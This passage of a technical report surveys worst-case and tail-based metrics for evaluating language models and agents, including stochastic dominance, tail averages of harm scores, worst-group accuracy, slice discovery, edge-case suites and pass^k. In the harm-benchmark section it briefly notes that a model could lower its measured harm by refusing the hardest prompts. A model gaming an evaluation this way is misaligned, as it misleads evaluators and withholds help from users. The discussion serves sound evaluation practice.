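A more familiar way to penalise risk is to subtract the standard deviation from the mean. This can favour the worse model, because the standard deviation also rises when some answers are unusually good. Suppose one model always scores 0.5, and another scores 0.5 on 90 per cent of questions and 1 on the rest. The second never scores lower than the first, but its mean is 0.55 and its standard deviation is 0.15, so the difference is 0.40, compared with 0.50 for the first. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) note in *Risk Aware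 Benchmarking of Large Language Models* that this measure can contradict second-order dominance, and they recommend measures based on tail averages instead.

### An early ranking by tails

Nitsure and colleagues applied stochastic dominance to twelve language models, using 5,000 test instructions with known good answers. They compared each model's answer with the known good one on eight automatic metrics. For each metric, they pooled the scores from all models and instructions, then replaced each score with the share of the pool that it beat. They combined each answer's eight shares using a geometric mean, so a very poor result on any one metric sharply lowered the combined score.

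Strict dominance is hard to establish from a finite sample, so the researchers measured how far each pair of models was from it. For second-order dominance, they plotted a running total of each model's quantiles, starting from the lowest, against the quantile level. They then squared the gap between two models' curves and calculated the share of the total squared gap that came from levels where a given model's curve was below its rival's. A share of 0 means the model dominates, and a share of 1 means its rival does. They ranked the models by their average share against the other eleven, with a statistical test for every pair.

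They compared the ranking by second-order dominance with the ranking by mean win rate, a common leaderboard statistic that measures how often a model beats its rivals but not by how much. OpenAssistant came first in both rankings. Google's Flan-T5 was sixth by win rate and last by second-order dominance. StableLM fell from eighth to eleventh, and no other model moved more than two places.

Flan-T5's fall is good evidence against ranking by wins alone, but it does not show that the ordinary mean would have missed the problem, because the mean, unlike a win rate, reflects the size of each win and loss. It is also unclear how much of the fall comes from the tail. Flan-T5 was already eleventh on the combined score under first-order dominance, which compares quantiles at all levels. When the researchers instead ranked the models on each metric and merged the eight rankings, Flan-T5 was eighth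 by first-order dominance and twelfth by second-order dominance, which suggests a larger role for the tail.

The paper also reports that its ranking agrees with ChatGPT's judgements better than the win rate does. That agreement is partly built in, because the researchers also used second-order dominance to turn ChatGPT's judgements into a ranking.

Their other experiment found little difference between the two kinds of dominance. Five models completed each of about 20,000 prompts ten times. Half of the prompts were toxic and half were harmless, and an automated service rated the text on six measures such as insults and threats. First-order and second-order dominance ranked the five models identically on the combined set. The choice of text to rate mattered more, as Falcon 40B ranked fourth when the service rated only the completion and second when it rated the prompt and completion together.

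### Social harm in eleven models

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) compares tail averages directly with means. The researchers gave eleven models 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects and took one answer to each. Three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. The graders rated four kinds of harm from 0 to 1: bias, unfair treatment, ethical problems, and unsound or overconfident claims. The researchers then combined the graders' ratings into a score between their average and their maximum, which gives extra weight to the most severe grader.

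They then combined the four kinds of harm, h₁ to h₄, into a single loss:

H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)

L = −log(1 − H)

H stays between 0 and 1, and L stretches out its upper end. An H of 0.9 becomes an L of about 2.3, and 0.99 becomes about 4.6. The headline statistic is the average L over the worst five per cent of prompts, or about 45 of the 901. High values are bad. Seven of the eleven models show the pattern:

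| Model | Mean of L | Tail average of L | Tail average of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 0.772 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 0.962 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 0.965 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.868 | 0.971 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.589 | 3.895 | 0.967 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 | 0.984 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 0.998 |

The paper's rankings by mean L and by tail average of L are almost the same, although it argues that averages hide the tail. Of the 55 pairs of models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet change order, swapping second and third place. Their means differ by only 0.014, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals for their tail averages overlap (3.15 to 3.83 and 3.30 to 4.25), so the swap may well be chance. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-Chat rank seventh and eighth on both measures in the paper's figures, although the paper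 also presents them as a pair whose order changes.

Abhishek and colleagues propose setting a maximum tail average and excluding every model above it. Five models would pass with a limit of 4, and the same five would pass with a limit of 0.6 on the mean instead.

The tail averages are more informative about how concentrated each model's harm is. The share of a model's total L that comes from the worst five per cent of prompts is 0.05 times the tail average, divided by the mean. That share is about 54 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured harm comes from about 45 prompts, few enough for a person to read in an afternoon, while the Llama model's harm is spread much more widely.

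The researchers also split each tail average into contributions from the four kinds of harm, which is possible because L is a sum of four terms (apart from a tiny constant that prevents infinite values). In the worst five per cent of answers from Llama 3.3 70B, bias contributed 43.5 per cent of the loss. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, unsound or overconfident claims contributed the most, at 32.7 per cent. A percentile can't be split this way because it marks a single point in the distribution.

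The last two columns of the table show a weakness of the tail average. Gemini 2.5 Pro does slightly better than Qwen3-235B by the tail average of L and slightly worse by the tail average of H. L and H put every answer in the same order, so the reversal comes entirely from how far apart each scale places the bad answers. The gap between the two models on the L scale is too small to be statistically meaningful, but the problem is general, because a tail average depends on how much worse a score of 0 is than a score of 0.20. A percentile ranking depends only on the order of the answers, which is an argument for using it when a rubric's numbers are little more than labels.

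The results also depend on the graders and on what they count as harm. Two of the three graders were among the models under test. Dropping GPT-5.1 from the panel left the ranking by tails unchanged, but dropping either of the others reversed the order of three of the 55 pairs. No human graders checked the ratings. A refusal can score as harmless, so a model could improve its tail by refusing the hardest prompts.

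## The worst-served group and hand-picked hard cases

To find out who gets poor service, a tester has to average the scores within each group or user and then look at the lowest averages. A tail average over single answers doesn't show whether the same people keep getting the bad answers.

### Named groups and thousands of users

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among a stated set of groups:

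worst-group accuracy = the minimum, over all groups g, of (correct answers in g / test cases in g)

A per-user percentile is calculated from each user's accuracy. If the tenth percentile is 0.54, a tenth of users get correct answers at most 54 per cent of the time.

Worst-group accuracy suits a handful of groups with hundreds of cases each, especially when someone could act on knowing which group scores worst. It works poorly for thousands of individual users, because the lowest score would usually belong to someone with few requests and bad luck. A percentile of per-user scores is steadier and requires only an account number for each user. But it doesn't show what the badly served users have in common, and the 10th percentile stays the same however far the scores below it fall.

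*WILDS*, by Koh and colleagues, uses both statistics. In one test, a small language model classifies online comments as toxic or harmless, and the main score is its accuracy on the worst of 16 groups. The groups are the toxic and the harmless comments that mention each of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. If toxic and harmless comments were not separated, a model could have the same accuracy on two identities even if it flagged harmless comments about one and missed abuse about the other. In another test, a model predicts star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews by 1,334 people whose reviews it has never seen, and the main score is the tenth percentile of accuracy per reviewer. In a third, a model classifies satellite images and is scored on the worst of five world regions.

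| Test | Average accuracy | Tail statistic | Tail accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 92.2% | Worst of 16 groups | 56.0% |
| Amazon reviews | 71.9% | Tenth percentile of reviewers | 53.8% |
| Satellite images from 2016 on | 53.0% | Worst of five regions | 32.3% |

These models date from 2021 and are tiny by current standards, but the gaps are still instructive because they have different causes. In the comment data, much of the gap arose because toxic comments were rare in training. Giving toxic and harmless comments equal weight raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2 per cent and lowered average accuracy to 89.8 per cent. The original model was right on only 57.4 per cent of toxic comments that mentioned the smaller religions. After a similar rebalancing, accuracy on that group was 72.0 per cent, and the lowest-scoring of the 16 groups was toxic comments that mentioned Christians,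 at 69.2 per cent. A developer who tracked only the smaller religions would have missed the new lowest-scoring group, although the difference between the two groups is small enough to be chance.

Chance explains part of the Amazon gap. Koh and colleagues calculated that if every reviewer's ratings were equally easy to predict, the tenth percentile would still be 65.4 per cent, because accuracy measured on 75 reviews per person varies by chance. This variation accounts for 6.5 of the 18.1 points between the average and the tenth percentile. Some of the rest may come from reviewers whose text gives little indication of their rating. The test includes only people who had written at least 150 reviews, so it doesn't measure accuracy for occasional customers.

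The satellite result shows that the worst-served group can change over time. Africa had the second-best accuracy of any region, 69.1 per cent, on images from before 2013, the period of the training data, but by far the worst on images from 2016 onwards.

### Training for the worst group

Once a tester has named the groups, a developer can train for the worst-served one. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained models to minimise the highest average loss of any group, instead of the usual average loss over all examples. One test used photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appeared over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land, so a model could do well by looking at the background and ignoring the bird. In the other tests, models had to identify the hair colour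 of celebrities, where blond men were rare, and judge whether one sentence contradicts another, where words like "never" were a misleading clue.

| Test | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Group training, stopped early: average | Group training, stopped early: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
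| Sentence pairs | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

The new objective was not enough by itself. A large network can fit every training example, including the 56 unusual waterbirds, which brings its loss on the worst group close to zero and leaves the objective nothing to improve. The network may have memorised those pictures without learning to recognise the bird. With the new objective but standard settings, worst-group accuracy on hair colour stayed at 41.1 per cent. Stopping training early prevented the perfect fit, but without the new objective it reduced accuracy on the worst bird group to only 6.7 per cent.

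The gains did not carry over well to *WILDS*. There, Koh and colleagues found that group training raised the worst-group figure on toxic comments from 56.0 to 70.0 per cent, barely more than the simple rebalancing did. It also slightly lowered the tail figures for reviews and satellite images.

### Languages and dialects in current models

The strongest models now show small gaps between major languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports scores on a set of knowledge questions in 14 languages, as a percentage of each model's English score. Claude Fable 5.2 averages 99.4 per cent across the 14 and scores lowest in Yoruba, at 98.5. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 averages 96.3, with 98.1 in Spanish and 87.0 in Yoruba. Users who switch to the smaller model to save money therefore lose much more accuracy in Yoruba than in Spanish. Up to 1.7 per cent of the questions are missing from any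 one score because a safety filter blocked them or the model didn't answer, which is slightly more than Fable's 1.5 per cent gap in Yoruba. The full question set covers 42 languages, so the lowest of the 14 may not be the lowest overall.

Dialects are a harder test, because speakers may not think of themselves as using another language. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave eight models about 1,200 reasoning problems in Standard American English and the same problems in African American English. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, since replaced by newer models, scored 91.1 per cent on the standard versions and 88.0 per cent on the African American English versions when it reasoned step by step, which is about a third more errors. All eight models had a gap, the largest being 5.7 points for the small Llama 8B. In a related experiment on nine smaller models, the dialect lowered accuracy by 3.09 points, while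 random character changes and machine translation lowered it by between 0.04 and 1.23 points, so a test using random typos would have missed most of the effect.

Broad language labels can also hide much larger gaps. *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026) tested how well openly available models could define words from the German dialect of Mainz. On average they got 4.24 per cent right, compared with 86.89 per cent for English words. The test covers only vocabulary, and people from Mainz can switch to standard German, but a single score for "German" would not show them this weakness.

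The worst-served group can also be the largest. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) measured how the word error rate in speech recognition changes when developers remove parts of a model to make it cheaper to run. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Black speakers contributed 7,799 of the 26,417 recordings, more than any other group, and had the highest error rate at every stage.

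| Speakers | Full model | Lightest pruning | Deepest pruning shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 21.6% | 21.1% | 37.6% |
| Black | 27.2% | 28.1% | 51.0% |
| Asian | 13.7% | 13.1% | 26.5% |

Light pruning appeared to improve the model slightly overall, but it made the worst group's results slightly worse. With deep pruning, the gap between Black and Asian speakers' error rates grew from 13.5 to 24.5 points, while the ratio of those rates fell from 1.99 to 1.92. Whether the disparity grew depends on whether a reader cares about the gap or the ratio, and the paper reports both. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, finds that most studies list each group's result without combining them into a single measure, so readers have to compare the groups themselves but can choose how to do it.

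*Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026) studies models that inflect Japanese verbs. The models were about 98 per cent accurate, and their errors clustered in rare classes of verb. The paper uses another ratio, a group's share of all errors divided by its share of the data, which equals the group's error rate divided by the overall error rate. In the reporting grid for the medicines model, questions about newborns made up a third of the edge cases and 38 of the 60 failures, so their ratio was 1.9.

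### Groups that nobody labelled

A tester can calculate worst-group accuracy only for groups that someone has recorded. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines how a model can do badly on an unlabelled kind of case within a broader category such as "lung cancer". The paper calls this hidden stratification.

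Their most worrying example is a model that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. In the test set, 80 per cent of the collapsed lungs already had one. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without. The model had apparently learned to use the drain as a clue, so it was least reliable for untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

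Reviewing errors by hand worked here because the pattern was visible and the radiologist recognised it. Experts can also label finer categories before testing. One expert did this for a hip-fracture model that detected 98.1 per cent of fractures overall but 90.0 per cent of 38 subtle ones. Labelling this way takes a lot of expert time and covers only the categories the expert thinks of.

Automatic methods group the test cases by the similarity of the numbers that the network computes internally for each one, then compare the groups' error rates. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version. On the chest X-rays, 17 per cent of images showed a drain in the cluster with many errors, compared with 84 per cent in the cluster with few. A person looking at the two clusters would probably spot the difference. On X-rays of limbs, metal implants were about equally common in both clusters (29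 and 26 per cent), so comparing them would not have helped. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that such misses may happen because training tends to make a network less sensitive to differences irrelevant to its task, such as how a machine took the picture. Clusters of its internal numbers may then not separate images by those differences, even when they cause errors.

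Researchers now call this kind of search slice discovery. A slice is a set of test cases that share some trait. *GH-ESD* (2025) gives the usual definition of an error slice, which is a slice whose average loss exceeds the overall average by more than a chosen threshold. Any random handful of failures would meet that condition, so *Domino* (2022) also requires a slice to be coherent. It represents images and phrases in a common space so that it can describe each cluster in words. *BehaviorBox* (2025) adapts slice discovery to language models and looks for the kinds of text on which two models differ.

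Slice discovery is best for suggesting groups, which a tester then has to confirm on new cases. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that a model that does badly on a discovered slice often does well on the full set of cases that fit the slice's description. Suppose that a tool groups 12 failed questions and labels them "blood thinners". The tester collects 150 new questions about blood thinners, and the model answers 93 per cent of them correctly, slightly better than its average. The label fits the 12 failures, but something other than their topic made them hard. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) states that its method can find a kind of error only if the test data already contain it.

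### Who decides what counts as a group?

A minimum over groups depends on how someone draws the groups. Suppose that a medicines model answers 1,000 questions, in English or Polish, about adults or children:

| Questions | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English, adult | 564 of 600 | 94% |
| English, child | 184 of 200 | 92% |
| Polish, adult | 138 of 150 | 92% |
| Polish, child | 30 of 50 | 60% |
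| All | 916 of 1,000 | 91.6% |

Worst-group accuracy is 84 per cent if the tester groups by language, 85.6 per cent by age, and 60 per cent by both. A developer who wants a flattering figure can use broad groups, and a critic can keep dividing them until some tiny group has an accuracy of 0. On this view, the statistic depends as much on how the tester chooses the groups as on the model.

To avoid choosing groups after seeing the results, testers can fix the groups beforehand, give reasons for them and publish every group's score and size. Koh and colleagues did much of this for the toxic comments. They merged several small identities so that every group had at least 500 comments, and explained which identity they left out for lack of data. But this approach can't cover every combination of attributes. Six attributes with four values each give 4,096 combinations, so a test of 10,000 cases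 would average fewer than three per combination. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) describes covering all such intersections as infeasible.

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, offer a more ambitious reply. The tester chooses some attributes and a minimum size, and the method finds the worst average over every subpopulation of at least that size. If μ(z) is the model's average loss on inputs with attributes z, and α is the minimum share of the population, then

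W_α = the highest average of μ(z) over any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the inputs

The worst group is easy to find if μ is known. It consists of the inputs with the highest μ, added in descending order until their share reaches α. Adding more could not raise the average, because no remaining input has a higher μ. The result is the average of the worst α share of the μ values, which is the tail average applied to averages within attributes instead of single losses. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, describe the same operation as deleting inputs with low losses.

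In the table, the worst 5 per cent are the 50 Polish questions about children, with 60 per cent accuracy. The worst 20 per cent are those 50 and any 150 from the two groups at 92 per cent, so their accuracy is

(50 × 0.60 + 150 × 0.92) / 200 = 84 per cent

Any group that a critic defines by language and age has at least this accuracy if it makes up at least 20 per cent of the questions. The calculation can also start from the lowest acceptable accuracy. If that is 80 per cent, every such group that makes up at least 13.3 per cent of the questions meets it. Li and colleagues call this threshold share a certificate of robustness, and a smaller share is better.

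The choice of attributes still matters. If they include everything about each case, μ is the loss on that case, and W_α is the ordinary tail average of single results. The model got 84 questions wrong, and all of them are among the worst 200 results, so accuracy on those 200 is 58 per cent instead of 84 per cent. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes training on this version when the groups are unknown, because it gives an upper limit on the loss of any large enough group. The limit can be very pessimistic, since the worst single results may have nothing in common except that the model got them wrong.

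When there are many attributes, most combinations have too few cases to average directly. Li and colleagues use part of the data to train a second model that predicts the loss from the attributes. They then calculate the tail average of its predictions on the rest of the data, with a correction for its errors. To choose the minimum group size, they suggest starting from a group that the tester wants to protect. In a dataset of patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, the smallest racial group aged 50 or over made up 5 per cent of patients, so a tester who wants to cover all such groups would set the minimum at that share.

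This answers the charge of hand-picking well, because a tester has to defend only a list of attributes and one number. It doesn't help with groups that the attributes miss. If nobody had recorded whether a question concerned a child, the tester would have seen 84 per cent for Polish and never found the group at 60 per cent.

Any group can score low without the developer having neglected it. Koh and colleagues examined a model that predicted whether a person stopped by New York police was carrying a weapon. When they set it to find 60 per cent of all the weapons, 13.5 per cent of the Black pedestrians it flagged had one, compared with 36.2 per cent of the white pedestrians it flagged. Training on the same number of stops, all of Black pedestrians, gave 13.1 per cent for Black pedestrians, so a shortage of examples was probably not the cause. The information officers recorded may have been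 less predictive for that group. If so, the people in it still face the same wrong predictions, but the remedy would be better information or not using the model, since more training on the same data would be unlikely to help.

### Hand-built suites of hard cases

Some failures are so rare or serious that a tester wants to check for them directly with an edge-case suite, a fixed list of difficult inputs that people write or collect. For the medicines model, a pharmacist might contribute a question from a patient who has confused milligrams with micrograms.

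The most serious cases can be must-pass tests, where a single failure blocks the release. This suits errors that are unacceptable however good the other answers are, such as recommending ten times the correct dose. The team needs a precise rule for what counts as a failure, because a grading mistake would block a release too. It also has to decide beforehand how many times to run each case, since answers can vary between runs.

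A team can weight each failure by its severity. Suppose a suite has two cases about dangerous doses and 38 about minor faults, and each minor case has a weight of 1. One model fails a single dose case, and another fails all 38 minor ones. If each dose case has a weight of 50, the first model loses 36 per cent of the total weight and the second loses 28 per cent, so the second looks better. If each dose case has a weight of 10, they lose 17 and 66 per cent, and the first looks better. The team can't determine the right weight from the test results. If it believes that no number of minor faults is as bad as one dangerous dose, it should remove the dose cases from the weighted score and make them must-pass tests.

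Incidents are a good source of new cases. After the model gives a harmful answer in real use, the team saves the input, along with the earlier messages, files and tool results the model had, and reruns it after every change to catch the fault if it returns. These regression cases work better with a few variants, because developers can easily fix one exact wording and leave the weakness in place. As the collection grows, rerunning every case takes a lot of compute, and *CASPER* (2026) proposes a way to choose which slices to test first after a change to a system built on a language model.

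A suite can prove that a failure exists. If the developer says that the model never recommends more than the maximum dose, one correctly graded counterexample refutes the claim, however strange the question was. Passing all 40 cases shows only that the model gave acceptable answers to those inputs on those runs. Because the cases were not drawn at random, the result puts no upper bound on the failure rate on other inputs.

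As with OpenAI's selected prompts, the share of failed cases doesn't show how often users encounter a failure. Suppose version 1 of the model fails five of the 40 cases, each describing a situation that arises once in a million requests. Version 2 passes all five but fails a different case, about patients who take a tablet twice by mistake, which arises 200 times in a million requests. The suite's failure rate drops from 12.5 to 2.5 per cent, but if the models fail every time these situations arise, failures in real use rise from 5 to 200 per million requests.

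## The worst of several wordings and the worst of several runs

A hand-built suite depends on someone thinking of the hard cases. A tester can also look for a tail within an ordinary test case by giving it to the model k times and keeping the lowest score. Rewording the request each time shows how much the result depends on phrasing, and repeating it word for word shows how much it depends on chance.

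### The lowest of k scores

Let X₁ to X_k be the scores from k independent tries at one test case. The worst-of-k score is

W_k = E[min(X₁, …, X_k)]

averaged over all test cases. With k = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and every extra try can only lower it. A worst-of-ten score therefore can't be compared with a worst-of-five score, and neither means much unless the tester reports k.

The worst-of-k score is closely related to the tail average, because it is also a weighted average of the quantiles q_u:

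W_k = ∫₀¹ q_u × k(1 − u)^(k−1) du

The worst-of-k score gives some weight to every quantile, but far more to the low ones, whereas the tail average leaves out everything above a chosen level. With k = 10, the worst five per cent of answers carry 40 per cent of the weight, and the better half carry about 0.1 per cent.

A tester who has more than k scores for a test case can average the minimum over every possible set of k. If x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ x_n are the n scores in order, x_j is the lowest in a set when the other k − 1 members all come from the n − j scores above it. The estimate is therefore

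Ŵ_k = the sum of x_j × C(n − j, k − 1) / C(n, k), for j from 1 to n − k + 1

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose that a medicines model answers one question ten times and scores 0 once, 0.20 once and 0.90 eight times. The mean is 0.74. Of the 120 possible sets of three answers, 36 contain the 0, another 28 contain the 0.20 but not the 0, and 56 contain neither. The worst-of-three estimate is

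(36 × 0 + 28 × 0.20 + 56 × 0.90) / 120 = 0.47

With k = 10 there is only one set, so the estimate is the lowest score, 0. That figure depends entirely on one answer, so it is better to run each case more than k times.

### Rewording the request

*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) defines worst-prompt performance as a model's lowest score across wordings of a request that are equal in meaning and fluency. Its test, RobustAlpacaEval, uses a small collection of everyday requests. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each, and people checked and corrected them. An automated grader estimated the chance that each answer was better than GPT-4 Turbo's, so 50 per cent means the two models were equally good. The worst and best figures below take the lowest and highest scores among each request's eleven wordings, including the original, then average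 them over requests.

| Model | Original wording | Average wording | Worst wording | Best wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 17.46% | 19.96% | 5.44% | 39.88% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 25.61% | 19.52% | 5.42% | 43.54% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 27.48% | 23.97% | 4.83% | 52.05% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 32.23% | 29.18% | 9.38% | 54.86% |

These models are long out of date, but the spread across wordings is striking. The largest Llama model was slightly ahead of GPT-4 Turbo on its best wordings and far behind on its worst. Hardly any real user would experience either extreme, because they would have to choose the best or worst wording for every request. Ordinary wording would give results closer to the average.

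Cao and colleagues conclude that larger models were no more robust, based on a standard deviation across wordings that rose from 13.3 points for the 7B model to 15.6 for the 70B model. This evidence is weak because the smaller model's scores were closer to zero, which left them less room to vary, and because the 70B model had the highest worst-wording score of the seven models tested.

The worst wordings differed between models, so testers can't reuse one list for every model. The three Llama models had the same worst wording on only about 2 per cent of requests, and the overlap across all seven models was close to zero. The researchers also couldn't predict the worst wording from the probability the model assigned to the text or from the model's internal states.

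Chance can also lower the minimum over wordings. If a model samples its answers at random, its scores will vary across eleven runs of a single wording, and the lowest will be below average. A good control is to run the original wording eleven times and take the minimum of those scores. If that minimum is 0.60 and the minimum over eleven wordings is 0.50, only the 0.10 difference is evidence that wording matters.

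Another way to remove the chance element is to make the model always choose the most probable next word. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, did this with 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and automatic checks removed any that seemed to change the meaning. When people reviewed about 1,250 pairs of questions, they judged 92 to 98 per cent to be equivalent, depending on the test. These are some of the results on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that invite common misconceptions:

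| Model | Right on original | Average over wordings | Right on every wording | Right on at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 28.8% | 29.6% | 13.1% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 55.8% | 40.2% | 72.2% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 65.2% | 61.3% | 44.1% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 85.7% |
| Qwen-3 32B, reasoning first | 81.8% | 80.3% | 69.8% | 87.6% |

GPT-4.1 was right on some wordings and wrong on others for about 27 per cent of questions. Its perturbed accuracy was still 73.7 per cent, against an ordinary accuracy of 76.3 per cent, a ratio of 0.97, because new successes offset most of the new failures. The model was right on every wording for only 58.5 per cent of questions, and dividing that by 76.3 gives a ratio of 0.77.

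The percentages in the last two columns depend on how many paraphrases passed the checks, which varied by question, so they can't be compared directly with figures from other tests. The mathematics results need more caution because the paper gives two figures for the share of problems in one school set that GPT-4.1 answered correctly in every wording, 70.0 per cent in one table and 87.2 per cent in another.

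Faghih and colleagues interpret a right answer to at least one wording as a sign that the model has the knowledge but can't always retrieve it. To recover that knowledge, they asked seven models to write their own paraphrases of a question before answering. Six of the seven gave more correct answers, but some also gave many more wrong ones because they declined fewer questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 per cent and its wrong answers from 39.5 to 68.2 per cent, so some of the right answers attributed to hidden knowledge may be guesses.

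There is also some evidence that newer models are less sensitive to wording. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether models misuse stored memories about a user, compared failure rates on 50 cases before and after rewording. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate of bringing memories into unrelated subjects fell from 36 to 34 per cent, a net change of one case, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 68 to 76 per cent. The overall rates were fairly stable, although different cases may have failed after rewording.

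A model may also score lower on paraphrases than on the original wording because it saw the original questions in training. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found such a drop in most of the models it tested. The drop tended to affect more models on older tests, which had more time to leak into training data, but the trend was not statistically significant. If memorisation is a concern, a tester can leave out the original and compare the paraphrases with one another.

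### Between the average and the worst wording

The average score across wordings can hide a bad wording. The minimum score gets lower as the tester tries more wordings, and it may depend on one that nobody would use. Several measures lie between the two. To compare them, let the loss L be one minus the score, and suppose that 95 per cent of a question's wordings have a loss of 0.1, 4 per cent have a loss of 0.5 and 1 per cent have a loss of 1.

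| Measure | Loss |
|---|---|
| Limit that 95% of wordings meet | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.125 |
| Power mean with p = 2 | 0.17 |
| Expected worst of ten random wordings | 0.31 |
| Limit that 99% of wordings meet | 0.50 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 0.60 |
| Power mean with p = 10 | 0.63 |
| Worst wording | 1.00 |

The power mean raises each loss to the power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root:

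M_p = (E[L^p])^(1/p)

The power mean of the losses across wordings equals the average when p = 1 and approaches the highest loss as p grows. It changes smoothly and takes every wording into account, but p has no everyday meaning, so it is hard to justify choosing 2 or 10.

A limit that most wordings must meet is easier to explain. The tester chooses what share of wordings may exceed the limit and reports the lowest limit on loss that the rest stay within. This limit is a quantile, so it isn't affected by how bad the exceptions are. If 5 per cent of wordings may exceed it, the limit in the example is 0.10, which is lower than the average loss.

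The expected worst of ten is also the loss that the unluckiest of ten people can expect when each asks the same thing in their own words. This holds only if the test wordings resemble what people write, and GPT-4's fluent paraphrases are a poor substitute for messages typed on a phone by someone in pain.

### Succeeding every time and succeeding once

For repeated runs on the same pass-or-fail task, researchers use two measures with confusingly similar names. If an agent succeeds on task i with probability p_i and the runs are independent, then

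pass^k = the average over tasks of p_i^k

pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k

Pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed, and pass@k is the probability that at least one does. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the lowest of k scores is 1 only when every run succeeds, so pass^k is the expected worst-of-k score. Likewise, pass@k is the expected best-of-k score.

Two agents can both succeed on 80 per cent of runs and still have different pass^8 and pass@8 scores. If the first has an 80 per cent chance of solving each task, its pass^8 is 0.8^8, or about 0.17, and its pass@8 is above 0.99999. If the second always solves the same 80 per cent of tasks and never solves the rest, its pass^8 and pass@8 are both 0.80. For any agent, pass^k lies between the mean success rate raised to the power k and the mean success rate itself. The closer it is to the mean success rate,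 the more the failures are concentrated in particular tasks.

With k = 2, this relationship is exact:

pass^2 = mean² + variance between tasks

mean − pass^2 = average variance within a task

Together these give the two parts of the total variance from the start of this report. A tester therefore needs only two runs per task to estimate how much of an agent's failure comes from hard tasks and how much from chance.

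To estimate pass^k from n runs with c successes, a tester might raise the observed success rate, c/n, to the power k. That overestimates it. If an agent has an 80 per cent chance on every task and the tester runs each task five times, this calculation gives about 0.585 for pass^3 on average, although the true value is 0.512. An unbiased estimate is the share of all sets of k runs that contain only successes:

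estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With four successes in five runs, four of the ten possible sets of three contain only successes, so the estimate is 0.4. For pass@k, the tester subtracts the share of sets that contain only failures:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Pass^k suits a repeated task that an agent has to get right every time, such as a nightly report. Pass@k suits work where someone can easily check each attempt and throw away the bad ones, such as a small program with good tests. It also suits measuring attacks, since an attacker may need only one success in k attempts. For an agent that acts on real accounts, pass@k can greatly overstate reliability, because a failed attempt may refund the wrong customer before a later one refunds the right one.

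Neither measure gives the chance of completing k different tasks in a row. If either agent attempts eight tasks drawn at random from a large pool, the chance that it completes all eight is 0.8^8, or about 17 per cent. The second agent has an advantage only when the same tasks return, or when its operator has learned which tasks not to give it.

### Current agents on repeated runs

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models twenty times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. In each run, the model talked to a simulated customer and worked on its own copy of a company's databases. Programs then checked the databases for wrong, missing or unwanted changes. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

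| Model | Success on a single run | All 20 runs succeed | Success rate on the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | about 36% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | about 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% | about 46% |

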